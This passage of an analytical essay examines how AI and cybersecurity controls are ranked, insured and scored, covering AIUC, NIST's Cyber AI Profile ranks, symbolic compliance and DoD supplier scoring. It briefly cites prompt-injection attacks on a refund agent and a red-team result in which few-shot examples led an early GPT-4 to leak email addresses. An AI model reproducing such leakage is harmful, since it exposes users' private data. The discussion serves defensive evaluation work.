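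Critics think AIUC has too many roles for this to work. Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

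According to Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, AIUC's team also identifies gaps in a company's controls, helps close them, and then tests the result. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser, but its independence doesn't extend to AIUC's own tests. A team that has spent weeks helping a retailer fix its agent may find it awkward to fail that agent.

The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, since the agencies didn't have to pay when bonds they had rated defaulted. AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Its incentive to refuse weak agents depends on how much of each loss it bears. Suppose that certifying and insuring a weak agent earns AIUC $50,000 a year after costs other than claims, and that expected claims are $200,000 a year. If AIUC pays every claim, it loses $150,000 and should refuse the certificate.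 If partner insurers pay 80% of the claims, AIUC's share is $40,000, so it makes $10,000 by knowingly certifying a weak agent. Those partners would have good reason to check AIUC's tests themselves.

Fortune reports that AIUC works with insurance partners but doesn't say how they divide the losses. I would most want to see that split, because the founders' argument depends on it.

Even an insurer that paid every claim would care only about the losses it covers. It can protect itself by excluding a risk from the policy, which does nothing for the people the agent harms. If a leaked customer record causes distress but no claim, the insurer has little reason to rank limits on the agent's access highly. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors can also choose which of their systems to certify.

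AIUC has warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". The same risk applies to AIUC, because a blind spot in its tests could affect every agent it certifies and every policy it sells.

### The missing field in incident records

In the same submission, AIUC proposes that financial institutions record AI incidents and near misses in a common format. The record would include the source of the failure, what went wrong, the consequences, how long detection took and the corrective action. It would also name the "control that prevented or limited loss".

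That last field would be very useful for ranking controls. Suppose a customer tricks the refund agent into approving $5,000 and the cap reduces the payment to $500. An ordinary incident report might record a prompt injection and a $500 loss, which makes the attack look minor and leaves out the cap. A report with AIUC's field would show that the cap reduced the loss. If it also recorded the size of the attempted refund, an analyst could calculate the $4,500 saving.

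Near misses matter for the same reason. AIUC defines them as events that could have become incidents but didn't, for example because a control worked. OWASP attributes the small number of recorded prompt injections to companies defending against them heavily. If that's right, records of near misses should show many injection attempts that a control stopped.

The field wouldn't be enough by itself, because common controls will appear in it more often than rare ones. Suppose caps limit the loss in 30 incidents and human approval in 10. If 300 companies have caps and 50 have approval, caps helped in 0.1 incidents per company and approval in 0.2, so approval may be more useful despite having fewer mentions. Analysts would also need to know how much money each agent handles. AIUC separately suggests tracking the number and type of financial actions an agent can take and the maximum value of its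 transactions, which would provide some of that information.

The proposal also suggests that little data exists today. AIUC insures AI agents, so it has more reason than most to record which controls limited which losses, yet it is still asking regulators to encourage a common format for those records. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC and Schellman, has a chapter titled "Lloyd's of London & Synthetic Loss Data". The title alone is weak evidence that insurers simulate losses, but it would make sense for them to do so while real claims are scarce. Simulated losses depend on assumptions about how often agents fail and how well controls work, so for now a ranking built on them would still rest largely on expert judgement.

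## The case against any general ranking

Critics of general rankings think a control's value changes with the system, the threats and the other controls in place, so a published rank will mislead many of the people who follow it. They think insurers couldn't write one list for everyone even if they had decades of real claims on AI agents and knew what every control had saved.

The best evidence for this view comes from NIST, which has rated the priority or criticality of controls or security outcomes in three publications. It dropped the ratings from the latest versions of two and has said it would prefer to drop them from the third.

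### How one order goes wrong

An agent that writes software has to run code to test it, so its owner may need a sandbox, a sealed environment in which the code can't reach other systems. A chatbot that can't run code doesn't need one. Owners also face different threats. A bank has to expect attackers who study its defences for months, while a small shop mostly faces fraudsters who try the same trick on everyone. The controls already in place can matter just as much, as they did for the refund agent.

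Ignoring these differences can be expensive. Suppose 100 companies can each afford a sandbox or a filter that looks for malicious messages, but not both. Sixty of them run chatbots, for which the filter saves $50,000 a year and the sandbox saves nothing. The other 40 run coding agents, for which the filter saves $10,000 a year and the sandbox saves $200,000.

| What the companies do | Total yearly saving |
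|---|---|
| All buy the filter | $3.4 million |
| Each tosses a coin | $5.7 million |
| All buy the sandbox | $8.0 million |
| Each buys the control that suits it | $11.0 million |

Ranking controls by which is best for most companies puts the filter first. Companies that follow this ranking will do worse, on average, than if they had chosen between the filter and the sandbox at random. Ranking by total savings puts the sandbox first. This is much better overall, but 60 of the companies that follow it will buy a control that is useless to them.

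The example also limits the case against a general ranking, because the best single ranking still achieves 73% of the possible savings. Dropping it would save at most another $3 million, or $30,000 per company, and only if the companies can work out for themselves which control they need.

### The priority codes in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 is the catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. In Revision 4, published in 2013, NIST gave the controls priority codes. An agency was supposed to implement P1 controls first, then P2, then P3, so that the controls others depend on would come early. NIST warned that an agency following this order could not assume any defined level of risk mitigation until it had implemented every control in its plan.

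An agency that had finished its P1 controls couldn't conclude that it had removed most of its risk, though a reader could easily take "P1" to mean "most important".

Revision 5, published in 2020, has no priority codes. NIST kept its baselines, which are sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and moved them to a companion volume. Agencies now start from the baseline that matches how much damage a failure of their particular system would do, and decide for themselves the order in which to implement the controls.

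### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST returned to ranking in December 2025. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, applied NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 outcomes, such as keeping logs or training staff, and groups them into six functions. The draft ranks every outcome three times, once for each of these areas:

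- Secure, which is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems
- Defend, which is about using AI for cyber defence
- Thwart, which is about resisting attackers who use AI

Rank 1 means high priority, rank 2 moderate and rank 3 "foundational". Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert judgement or both. The table shows how many outcomes have the top rank.

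| Function | Outcomes | Rank 1 in Secure | Rank 1 in Defend | Rank 1 in Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **106** | **23** | **28** | **24** |

Secure does not give its top rank to any recovery control. That suits a company that rents its model and can switch to another one after an attack. But Megas and colleagues warn that the worst incidents may require retraining a model completely, so recovery could be among the most expensive problems on the list for a company that trains its own.

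Preventing unauthorised software from running has rank 2 in Secure. According to the draft, organisations should usually restrict, sandbox or forbid an agent's ability to run arbitrary code. Rank 2 is probably too low for the owner of a coding agent, and this part of the advice is irrelevant to the owner of a chatbot that can't run code. The middle rank is a compromise that may suit neither owner.

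### The same outcome, ranked three ways

The draft ranks 76 of the 106 outcomes differently in different areas. It gives 24 of them rank 1 in one area and rank 3 in another, the largest difference possible.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining, replacing and removing software | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Managing systems and data through their life cycles | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Managing configurations | 1 | 1 | 3 |
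| Meeting legal and contractual requirements | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Some of these differences are justified. Software maintenance has the top rank in Thwart because attackers can use AI to find and exploit neglected code. But a company that wants to protect its own AI system from an attacker who uses AI falls under both Thwart and Secure, and Secure gives maintenance the bottom rank.

The draft has no rule for combining the ranks, and the choice of rule makes a huge difference. A company that treats an outcome as urgent if it has rank 1 in any area ends up with 48 urgent outcomes, almost half the list. One that requires rank 1 in all three ends up with six:

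- finding and recording vulnerabilities
- identifying threats
- estimating how likely the threats are and how much harm they could do
- training staff in general security awareness
- keeping logs
- working out the causes of an incident

These six outcomes are some evidence against the critics. If the top ranks in the three areas were unrelated, only one or two outcomes would rank at the top in all three, so a small core may matter almost everywhere. But the same team ranked all three areas, and most of the six help a company learn about its risks without directly reducing them. A company that had achieved all six would still have to choose between a sandbox and a filter.

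### What the ranks seem to measure

In the draft's Secure area, 47 of the 50 outcomes with rank 3 carry the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which marks outcomes judged to have nothing specific to AI. Only about a fifth of the other 56 do. The ranks therefore seem to follow how much AI changes a task at least as closely as how much harm the task prevents.

The ranking in Secure could badly mislead a start-up. Authenticating users, maintaining software and protecting data in transit all have rank 3, while keeping an inventory of data and its metadata has rank 1. A start-up that catalogues its training data before it fixes known flaws in its software has probably made a mistake.

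The same order can make sense for a large bank, because the bank already authenticates its users and patches its software. Megas and colleagues state that the profile assumes an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, so the ranks may be roughly right for the bank but wrong for the start-up.

The draft warns that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority and that organisations may need to adjust the ranks. It says the ranks are meant both to help organisations decide which outcomes to address sooner and to suggest the capabilities that "will provide the greatest impact" on the challenges in each area. These aims can conflict, as they do in the PCI DSS milestones.

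### Why NIST would rather drop the ranks

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft as a whole. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session on 28 April, reports that readers found the ranking unclear, and sets out four options:

1. Keep three levels, with better definitions and more consistent use.
2. Add a fourth level for work that has to come first, much like a prerequisite.
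3. Replace the ranks with a label for how far AI changes ordinary security practice: minimal, significant or substantial.
4. Publish no ranks, and keep the explanations and references for each outcome.

NIST preferred the fourth option. Its slides for the session, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), inadvertently support this choice by showing how confusing the alternatives could be. They apply each option to the management of identities and credentials. Under the second option, this outcome gets a 4 in Secure. That new level is for work that comes before everything else, but most readers would assume that a 4 comes after a 3.

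The slide for the third option labels the outcome "minimal" in Secure, where AI systems may need their own identities, and "substantial" in Thwart, where standard practices apply. These labels appear reversed under the option's own definition. They may be placeholders, but a reader cannot tell.

The third option deserved more attention than it got in this example. If the ranks in Secure already reflect how much AI changes a task, labelling them that way would be more accurate than using "high priority". A bank could use the new label to find the parts of its security programme that need revising, and a start-up would be less likely to read "minimal change" as permission to skip patching.

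NIST gives several reasons for removing the ranks. The closest to the critics' argument is that no single order could suit every organisation the profile is for, and that the profile can't cover every sector separately. Hospitals, retailers and operators of critical infrastructure use AI in different ways and answer to different regulators. The profile is also for organisations at very different stages of building a security programme.

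A general ranking can also make it harder to get money for security. Organisations may use the profile to justify budget requests, so a security manager who needs something with the lowest rank could find the document used against them. Suppose a hospital's biggest weakness is old software. When its security manager asks for money to replace it, the finance director could refuse because NIST gives software maintenance a 3, the lowest rank, even though NIST meant the rank as a suggestion.

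NIST also worries about conflicts with its other profiles. A company might use the AI profile together with one for its industry, and the two could rank the same outcome differently. Companies would resolve these conflicts differently and lose the common language that profiles are meant to provide. This problem is real, but NIST could reduce it by using the same ranking method in every profile, so it is a weaker argument against ranking itself.

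Finally, AI changes quickly, and an urgent task today may be routine in a few years. AIUC handles this by revising its standard every quarter. NIST works much more slowly, so its rankings would be more likely to become outdated, but that is partly a reason to leave rankings to organisations that can update them quickly.

### What the commenters asked for

NIST describes removing the ranks as the most viable option based on the feedback so far, but its summary of that feedback doesn't include any requests to remove them. The summary lists requests to change the terms, add a level, sharpen the definitions, explain the method and explain why an outcome's rank differs between areas. It covers only the main themes, so some commenters may have asked for removal, but the themes suggest that many wanted a better ranking.

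NIST's decision is weaker evidence for the critics because an unclear scale and an unexplained method would have caused trouble even if one order suited every company. NIST would have learned more about general rankings if it had published its method, asked several groups to apply it independently, and checked whether they agreed.

The decision isn't final either. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be an initial public draft, which should show whether NIST follows its own preference.

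### Does a narrower audience help?

If a general ranking fails because it has too many kinds of reader, a ranking for a single industry should work better. NIST agrees in its essay that ranking can work well in profiles for one sector. Profiles for a technology have a much wider audience, and NIST cites two that have no ranks, one for satellite networks and one for positioning, navigation and timing services.

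NIST's profile for semiconductor manufacturing doesn't fit this pattern. In a bulletin of 2 December, NIST (2026) announced a second public draft and listed the "removal of criticality tables" among the changes that address community feedback. The profile is for a single industry, so by NIST's earlier reasoning it was a promising place for criticality ratings.

The bulletin gives no specific reason for removing the tables. Chip makers may differ too much from one another to share one set of ratings. The new draft also clarifies that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory, so chip makers may instead have feared that regulators would treat the ratings as requirements. The first explanation would support the critics, but the second would show only that companies dislike being held to a rank. NIST is taking comments until 4 March 2027.

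A list for one type of system may work better than a list for one industry. NIST is writing a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which adapts SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. It plans separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and the development of secure AI systems. For each use case, the team assesses the risks, selects and adapts controls, and looks for gaps.

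An overlay for agents could treat sandboxes as essential without giving the same advice to the owner of a spam filter. Some differences would remain, because the same overlay would cover both a coding agent and a refund agent. The method also assumes an organisation already has a security programme, so a start-up would again have to work out which basics it was missing.

### Leaving the choice to each company

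ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, leaves more of the choice to the user than NIST's baselines do. It lists reference controls but does not rank them by general importance. A company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs and records the result in a statement of applicability, which has to justify both the controls it includes and those it leaves out.

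This handles the sandbox problem well. The owner of a chatbot can explain that its system never runs code, while the owner of a coding agent would struggle to justify leaving its agent unrestricted. The standard also requires a reason, which is more informative than a rank because readers can dispute the reason. But the method depends on the quality of the company's risk assessment. A company that has never heard of prompt injection won't select controls against it, and its auditors might not notice.

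The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, instead labels controls by features such as the part of the system they concern and the party responsible for them, for example the model's provider or the company that builds an application on it. A company that rents a model can use these labels to set aside the controls that are its supplier's responsibility. This shortens the list considerably for some users, and the labels rely on facts about the system that are easier to check than a claim about importance. The company still has to decide which of the remaining controls to implement first.

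### Who chooses when nobody publishes an order

Every company with a limited budget ranks its controls, whether or not it calls this a ranking. Defenders of published ranks argue that if standards bodies stop ranking controls, software vendors, auditors and whoever holds the budget will do it instead. None of them has to publish a method or invite comments on it.

Even an unranked list puts some items first. Suppose a company has the budget for only 23 outcomes and works through NIST's framework from the top. It will spend the whole budget on the Govern function and never reach staff training, access permissions or logs. It will have completed four of the 23 outcomes that the draft ranks as top priorities for Secure, compared with about five if it had chosen 23 outcomes at random.

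Compliance software is likely to have more influence than the page order. A vendor has to decide which missing controls to show customers first, and it has a commercial reason to favour the ones its product can check automatically. An auditor may prefer controls that are quick to verify, and a finance director may prefer cheap ones. These preferences would also exist under a published ranking, but a security manager could at least cite the ranking when arguing against them.

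NIST's budget argument can therefore be used for a ranking as well as against one. The hospital manager who wants to replace old software is better off without a document that ranks maintenance last, but a manager who wants better logs, which rank first in all three areas, loses a useful argument. Which effect matters more depends on how often the ranks are right, and NIST has published no estimate of that.

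Vendors could also do better than a public list. Unlike a printed ranking, software can sort controls for a particular agent based on whether it runs code, handles payments or reads medical records. But customers may not be able to see why one control ranks above another. More than 1,400 comments helped expose the problems in NIST's draft, but a vendor's default settings might never receive any.

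A standards body could also publish a conditional rule, instead of choosing between a universal ranking and none at all. In the example of the 100 companies, knowing whether the agent runs code is enough to get the full $11 million. Companies whose agents run code would buy the sandbox first, and the others would buy the filter. This rule would be as easy to publish as a ranking, and anyone could check it.

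Rules of this kind become harder to write as the number of relevant facts grows. The questions would have to cover both the system a company runs and the controls it already has, and ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Printing a separate list for each combination would be impractical, but software could apply the rules in seconds. If a standards body published the rules and left vendors to run them, each company would get its own ranking and the reasoning would stay open to criticism.

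## The case that rankings reward what is easy to document

Even a rule that suits a company perfectly does little good if the company can satisfy it with paperwork. The harshest critics of control tiers think companies often meet highly ranked controls on paper and carry on working as before. They also think the people who write rankings favour controls that leave a document behind, because auditors can check those quickly.

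### Policies that don't change the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal policies and departments partly to look legitimate. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many of these structures when researchers kept finding that daily work didn't follow them. Having the expected policies makes it easier to get loans, donations and customers, even if the policies don't make the organisation work any better, and lacking them risks accusations of negligence. In their example, No Smoking signs protect a business from such accusations whether or not anyone enforces them.

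Formal rules often get in the way of the work, because the rules are general and the work varies. Suppose a retailer's policy requires an employee to read every refund request over $100, and one morning 600 requests are waiting. The reviewers approve them in batches, and the policy stays as it is. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Strict inspection would expose the gap between policy and practice, so managers assume everyone is acting in good faith and keep inspections superficial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept the arrangement too.

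Meyer and Rowan expect less of this where customers can easily judge what an organisation produces, and more in places like schools, where they can't. By the same logic, the retailer has good reason to make its refund cap work, because wrong refunds show up in its own accounts. A leak of customer records mostly hurts other people and may never be discovered, so a data policy that nobody follows could last for years. If the theory is right, controls that protect outsiders are the most likely to exist only on paper.

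### Why an auditor might not notice

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in the 1990s that audits often check an organisation's system of control rather than the work itself. An auditor of the refund agent might confirm that the retailer has a review procedure and a log of approvals, but not notice if the reviewers approve everything. Reading the procedure takes an hour, while judging 600 refunds takes days and requires a good knowledge of the returns policy.

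Power later applied the argument to risk management. According to a case study published by REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, he argued that easily auditable risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones, and that focusing on single firms hid the risks from connections between them. REF case studies exist to show that research has had influence, so this one summarizes Power's view without testing it.

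Maltby acknowledges in *There is no such thing as audit society*, a critical reply to Power, that Power's terms spread widely through the social sciences and serious journalism. That popularity is weak evidence for the theory. Almost every audit looks at some records and some real work, so Power's claim is hard to test until someone specifies how much of each would count against it.

### How paperwork can redefine a rule

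Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, argues that companies' paperwork can change what a law means in practice. Edelman studied US employment discrimination law, and Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, applies the theory to privacy after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at software vendors. The process has four steps:

1. Legislators pass a law that is vague or mostly about procedure.
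2. Compliance staff decide what it requires, often with the aim of reducing their company's legal risk.
3. They create policies, training courses and checklists, and other companies copy them.
4. Judges and regulators see these everywhere and begin to treat them as proof of compliance.

Waldman told Axios in *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) that privacy policies, impact assessments, training, audits and paper trails are among the stand-ins for real protection. Requiring an audit therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

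Some evidence supports the fourth step. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined federal discrimination rulings from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges inferred fairness from the existence of a policy without asking whether it worked. This could be partly because judges rely on a policy when the employee's case is already weak.

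*When organizations rule*, an earlier study of the same rulings by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that judges deferred to policies more often in cases about an employer's intentions, which nobody can observe directly. An auditor who can't tell whether a reviewer read a refund request is in a similar position and may accept a signature instead.

Kimberly Krawiec, a commentator on Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law. Parts of AI safety meet all three. "Appropriate human oversight" could mean almost anything, few companies know how much harm it prevents, and consultants and software vendors offer to interpret it for them. A $500 cap is much harder to fake, because anyone can test it by requesting $501. The theory is therefore more convincing for some controls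 on a list than for others.

### Rewarding one task and losing another

These accounts depend on people caring about appearances. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reach a similar conclusion about workers who hide nothing and simply respond to their pay. They begin with the dispute over tying teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

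In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a contractor. The contractor can spend time on finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can measure, or on things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The contractor finds both equally tiring and will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor spends no time on the unmeasured part.

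A contractor on a fixed wage doesn't mind how the time is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail. The contractor then stops attending to detail and the job becomes worthless, so the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward punctuality while those for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can reward speed without losing quality because they can specify and monitor quality.

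The result depends on two assumptions that may fail for AI safety. The first is that the tasks compete for the same time. If doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, rewarding the measured task can increase both. The second is that people will do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. A company that would never test its agent voluntarily won't start just because a framework stops rewarding documents.

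Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies besides weaker rewards. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time. A retailer could do the same by giving its testers a budget that nobody can spend on writing policies.

### A team with 100 hours

Suppose a safety team has 100 hours and spends d of them on documents and t on testing. A framework gives it credit of a√d + b√t, where a and b are the rewards for each task. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task earns less than the one before. The team gets the most credit when one more hour would earn the same on either task:

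a / (2√d) = b / (2√t), so d/t = (a/b)²

If a = 2 and b = 1, the team spends 80 hours on documents and 20 on testing. But if testing prevents more harm, so that harm reduction is √d + 2√t, the best split would be 20 hours on documents and 80 on testing. The table shows what happens when a control tier doubles one of the rewards.

| Situation | Hours on documents | Hours on testing | Harm reduction, as a share of the best possible |
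|---|---|---|---|
| No tier | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Tier doubles the reward for testing | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| Tier doubles the reward for documents | 94 | 6 | 65% |
| Best split | 20 | 80 | 100% |

A ranking can therefore correct the team's bias towards documents or make it worse. Putting testing in the top tier corrects most of the bias, but only if the auditor can tell whether the team really tested anything. If the auditor accepts a well-written report as proof, the extra credit goes to hours spent writing. The tier then doubles a instead of b, which raises writing to 94 hours and cuts testing from 20 hours to 6, even though the framework officially puts testing first.

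The example is unfair to rankings in fixing the team's budget at 100 hours, because a finance director may pay for more when a control is labelled "critical". A team that divides its time 94 to 6 needs about 151 hours to prevent as much harm as it did with 100 hours and no tier. A ranking that favours documents could therefore still do some good if it increased safety budgets by more than half, though the same money would do much more good if spent on testing.

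### In defence of documents

The example weights an hour of testing more heavily than an hour of writing, which defenders of documentary controls would dispute. Records make later checks possible. A dated record of the agent's settings, for example, may be the only way to discover that someone switched off the refund cap. Test results are also of little use if nobody writes them down and passes them to someone who can fix the problem.

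One can add this to the model by setting harm reduction to √(d × t), so that neither task reduces harm without the other. The best split is then 50 and 50, which is what putting testing in the top tier produces. Putting documents there achieves only 47% of the best result. Documents can therefore be essential and still not deserve the top tier, because the team was already spending plenty of time on them.

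Some practitioners go further and blame most AI failures on missing process. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) draws on audits of more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors and calls governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". It argues that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before launch. The paper gives no incident counts to support this, and its authors disclose that their company, Eticas, sells AI audits.

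The argument is still plausible, since people often skip a check because nobody told them to do it. But a rule requiring a fairness check reduces discrimination only if someone runs the check and acts on the result. That is a reason to rank the rule and the check together, but it doesn't justify a high rank for a rule that a company can satisfy by writing it down. Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognise this difference themselves, pointing out that ISO/IEC 42001 governs whether an organisation has a policy or procedure, not what its model does in a test.

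Their worked example also shows that a test can be as uninformative as a policy. It uses published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses entered earlier in a conversation. When researchers simply asked for the addresses, the model revealed them 0% of the time. When they first included one example of a model giving an address away, the rate was 51%, and with three examples it was 84%. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully report a perfect score. For this reason, Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the model on its worst result.

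Research on discrimination suggests that a document is more useful when it sets a target and an outsider checks whether the company meets it. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that many common measures, such as diversity training, did little for women and minorities. Agreements with the US government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting them increased their numbers in management, and the government holds companies to those agreements. An incident plan could work the same way if it required staff to stop the refund agent within ten minutes and an outsider timed them doing it.

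Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall, and they suggest that a public commitment can make people work harder behind the scenes to live up to it. A retailer that announces a review policy, for example, may end up with more careful reviewers even if they never follow the policy exactly.

### What would count for and against the theory

The number of documentary controls in a framework can't show whether it favors them because they are easy to document. A company can satisfy about a third of AIUC-1's compulsory controls with documents alone, but that could also be true of a framework written by people who had good reason to think those documents valuable. Comparing companies doesn't help much more, because those with large budgets probably do more paperwork and more testing.

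A more informative study would follow the same companies before and after a framework moves a control to a higher tier. If the critics are right, testing hours should fall when a documentation control moves up. When a testing requirement moves up and auditors accept reports as proof, companies should produce more reports without finding and fixing more flaws. If testing holds steady or increases in both cases, documentation and testing don't compete in the way the critics assume.

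Meyer and Rowan proposed a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would describe different environments to managers and ask how they would divide their time between keeping up appearances and monitoring the work. A version for AI safety could give security managers the same budget and list of controls but randomly vary the controls' tiers. It would measure only what managers say they would do, which is a serious weakness because the theory is about the gap between plans and practice.

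Unannounced tests would come closer to measuring the gap between documented controls and working ones. Suppose testers try to get refunds above the cap from 200 agents. All the owners claim to have a cap, but only half have complete paperwork for it. If 30 agents in each half pay out, the paperwork doesn't help predict whether a cap works. If five pay out in the documented half and 30 in the other, complete paperwork is at least a good sign, although careful companies may simply be better at both documenting caps and enforcing them.

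Critics need to state their predictions before anyone runs such tests. Otherwise they can explain away any result, dismissing a clean audit as ceremony and citing a failed one as proof of decoupling. Their claim about the people who write rankings needs a different test, one that compares documentary and technical controls that prevent about the same amount of harm. If the documentary controls consistently ranked higher, that would be good evidence of a bias towards paperwork.

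## Do the points and severity labels measure anything?

Ranks have their most direct effect when they are converted into points. An assessor adds up the points, and the total can determine whether a company may bid for a contract. Compliance software shows a similar total on a dashboard, where managers can track it.

Points can look like measurements when they are only severity labels rewritten as numbers, such as 5 for "critical" and 1 for "optional". A total measures safety only if a 5-point control prevents about five times as much harm as a 1-point control, and if the harm each control prevents doesn't depend much on which other controls are in place.

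### How the Defense Department scores its suppliers

NIST SP 800-171 is a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive US government information. It covers company networks in general, but the Defense Department's scoring of it is unusually explicit. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it misses. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* gives the current weights, which produce these totals.

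| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect of missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of protected information |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect |
| None | 1 | Nobody can complete the assessment |

A supplier loses 3 points instead of 5 if it has partly met either of two of the 44 requirements, the ones on multi-factor authentication and encryption. The requirement without points is a security plan, which describes the supplier's systems and how it protects them. A supplier that had only the plan would score −203.

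The weights come from an earlier methodology. DoD (2020) acknowledges that NIST doesn't prioritise the requirements, but argues that some affect security more than others. The methodology deducts 5 points for failing to limit access to authorised users, because this makes all the other access requirements ineffective. It deducts 3 for failing to encrypt protected information on a mobile device, because this endangers the data on that device but not on the network. It deducts 1 for reassigning an old user name too soon, because this could give someone access that nobody approved.

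These reasons are more useful than a bare label because a reader can dispute them. They support ranking the controls, but to add up the points, the Department also needs to justify the sizes of the weights. Its examples fit weights of 10, 3 and 1 just as well as 5, 3 and 1. Some of the weights are also debatable. For example, security awareness training is worth 5 points, while limiting each user to the access they need is worth 3.

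When the Department wrote the scoring into regulation, one commenter asked it to drop the weights. The Department replied that the scoring reflects "the relative risk to DoD information" when a supplier misses a requirement (Federal Register, 2024). This reply restates the purpose of the weights but provides no way to check them.

The Department's first example also undermines the practice of adding up points. By the Department's own reasoning, if a supplier lets anyone into its network, the other 21 access requirements do nothing. But a supplier that has met those 21 still keeps the 49 points they are worth, and if the open network is its only failure, it scores 105 out of 110.

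### What it takes to pass

A rule in the Federal Register (2025), in force since 10 November 2025, implements the contract requirements for these assessments. Suppliers that need level 2 of the programme, which uses the 110 requirements, can pass conditionally with gaps still open. According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, they must score at least 88 points, which is 80% of the number of requirements. No open gap can be worth more than 1 point, except for encryption that lacks a government validation, and a few 1-point requirements can't stay open either. Suppliers then have 180 days to close every gap before the conditional pass expires.

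The weights can decide which of two suppliers looks safer. Suppose company A misses one 5-point requirement and company B misses four 1-point requirements.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 105 | 106 |
| Score if the 5 were a 3 | 107 | 106 |
| Conditional pass | No | Yes, if all four gaps are allowed to stay open |

B scores higher, but if the Department changed the 5 to a 3, A would overtake it even though neither network had changed. A scores lower whenever the weight is above 4. Whether B should rank higher therefore depends on whether A's one gap is more dangerous than B's four together, and the Department's examples don't show that.

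The pass rule avoids this problem, because A fails whether it loses 5 points or 3 for its gap. But the rule conflicts with the score, which counts a 5-point gap the same as five 1-point gaps. Under the rule, A can't pass with 105 points, while a supplier with 22 one-point gaps can pass conditionally with 88.

The Department describes the limits on open gaps as a "risk-based decision" about what it will tolerate and for how long. That decision needs much less information than a score, because the Department only has to sort the requirements into those it will wait for and those it won't. This sorting is easier to defend than a claim that one gap equals five others. After the 180 days, the weights no longer matter, because a full pass requires closing every gap. At level 3, which is for the most sensitive information, the Department gives each of the 24 extra requirements one point.

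The 2020 methodology has another good feature. It attaches a level of confidence to each score, depending on who produced it:

- low if the supplier assessed itself
- medium if trained Department staff reviewed the supplier's security plan
- high if they also examined evidence and watched demonstrations

A buyer comparing two suppliers that both score 105 can learn more from these labels than from the scores. The scale rates how far to trust the evidence, so it doesn't correct the weights. An inspector who confirms every gap on site will still subtract 5 points for one gap and 1 point for another.

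### Points in compliance software

Compliance Manager, part of Microsoft's Purview software, gives a company points for the actions it has completed. Microsoft bases the points on whether an action prevents, detects or corrects a problem, and whether it is "mandatory". Here, "mandatory" means that users can't bypass the action, not that a law requires it.

| Type of action | Users can't bypass it | Depends on users following a policy |
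|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 27 | 9 |
| Detective | 3 | 1 |
| Corrective | 3 | 1 |

Under this scheme, a $500 cap in a refund agent's payment tool would earn 27 points, and a policy asking employees to check refunds before paying them would earn 9. An automatic payment log would earn 3, and a written incident plan that relies on staff would earn 1. The cap would earn 27 times as many points as the incident plan, which is some evidence that rankings don't always favour paperwork.

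But an action's type is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents. A $50,000 cap would also earn 27 points, even though it would never stop a wrong refund of $5,000. Human approval would earn the same number of points whether or not the retailer already had the $500 cap, but with the cap in place, approval loses most of its value.

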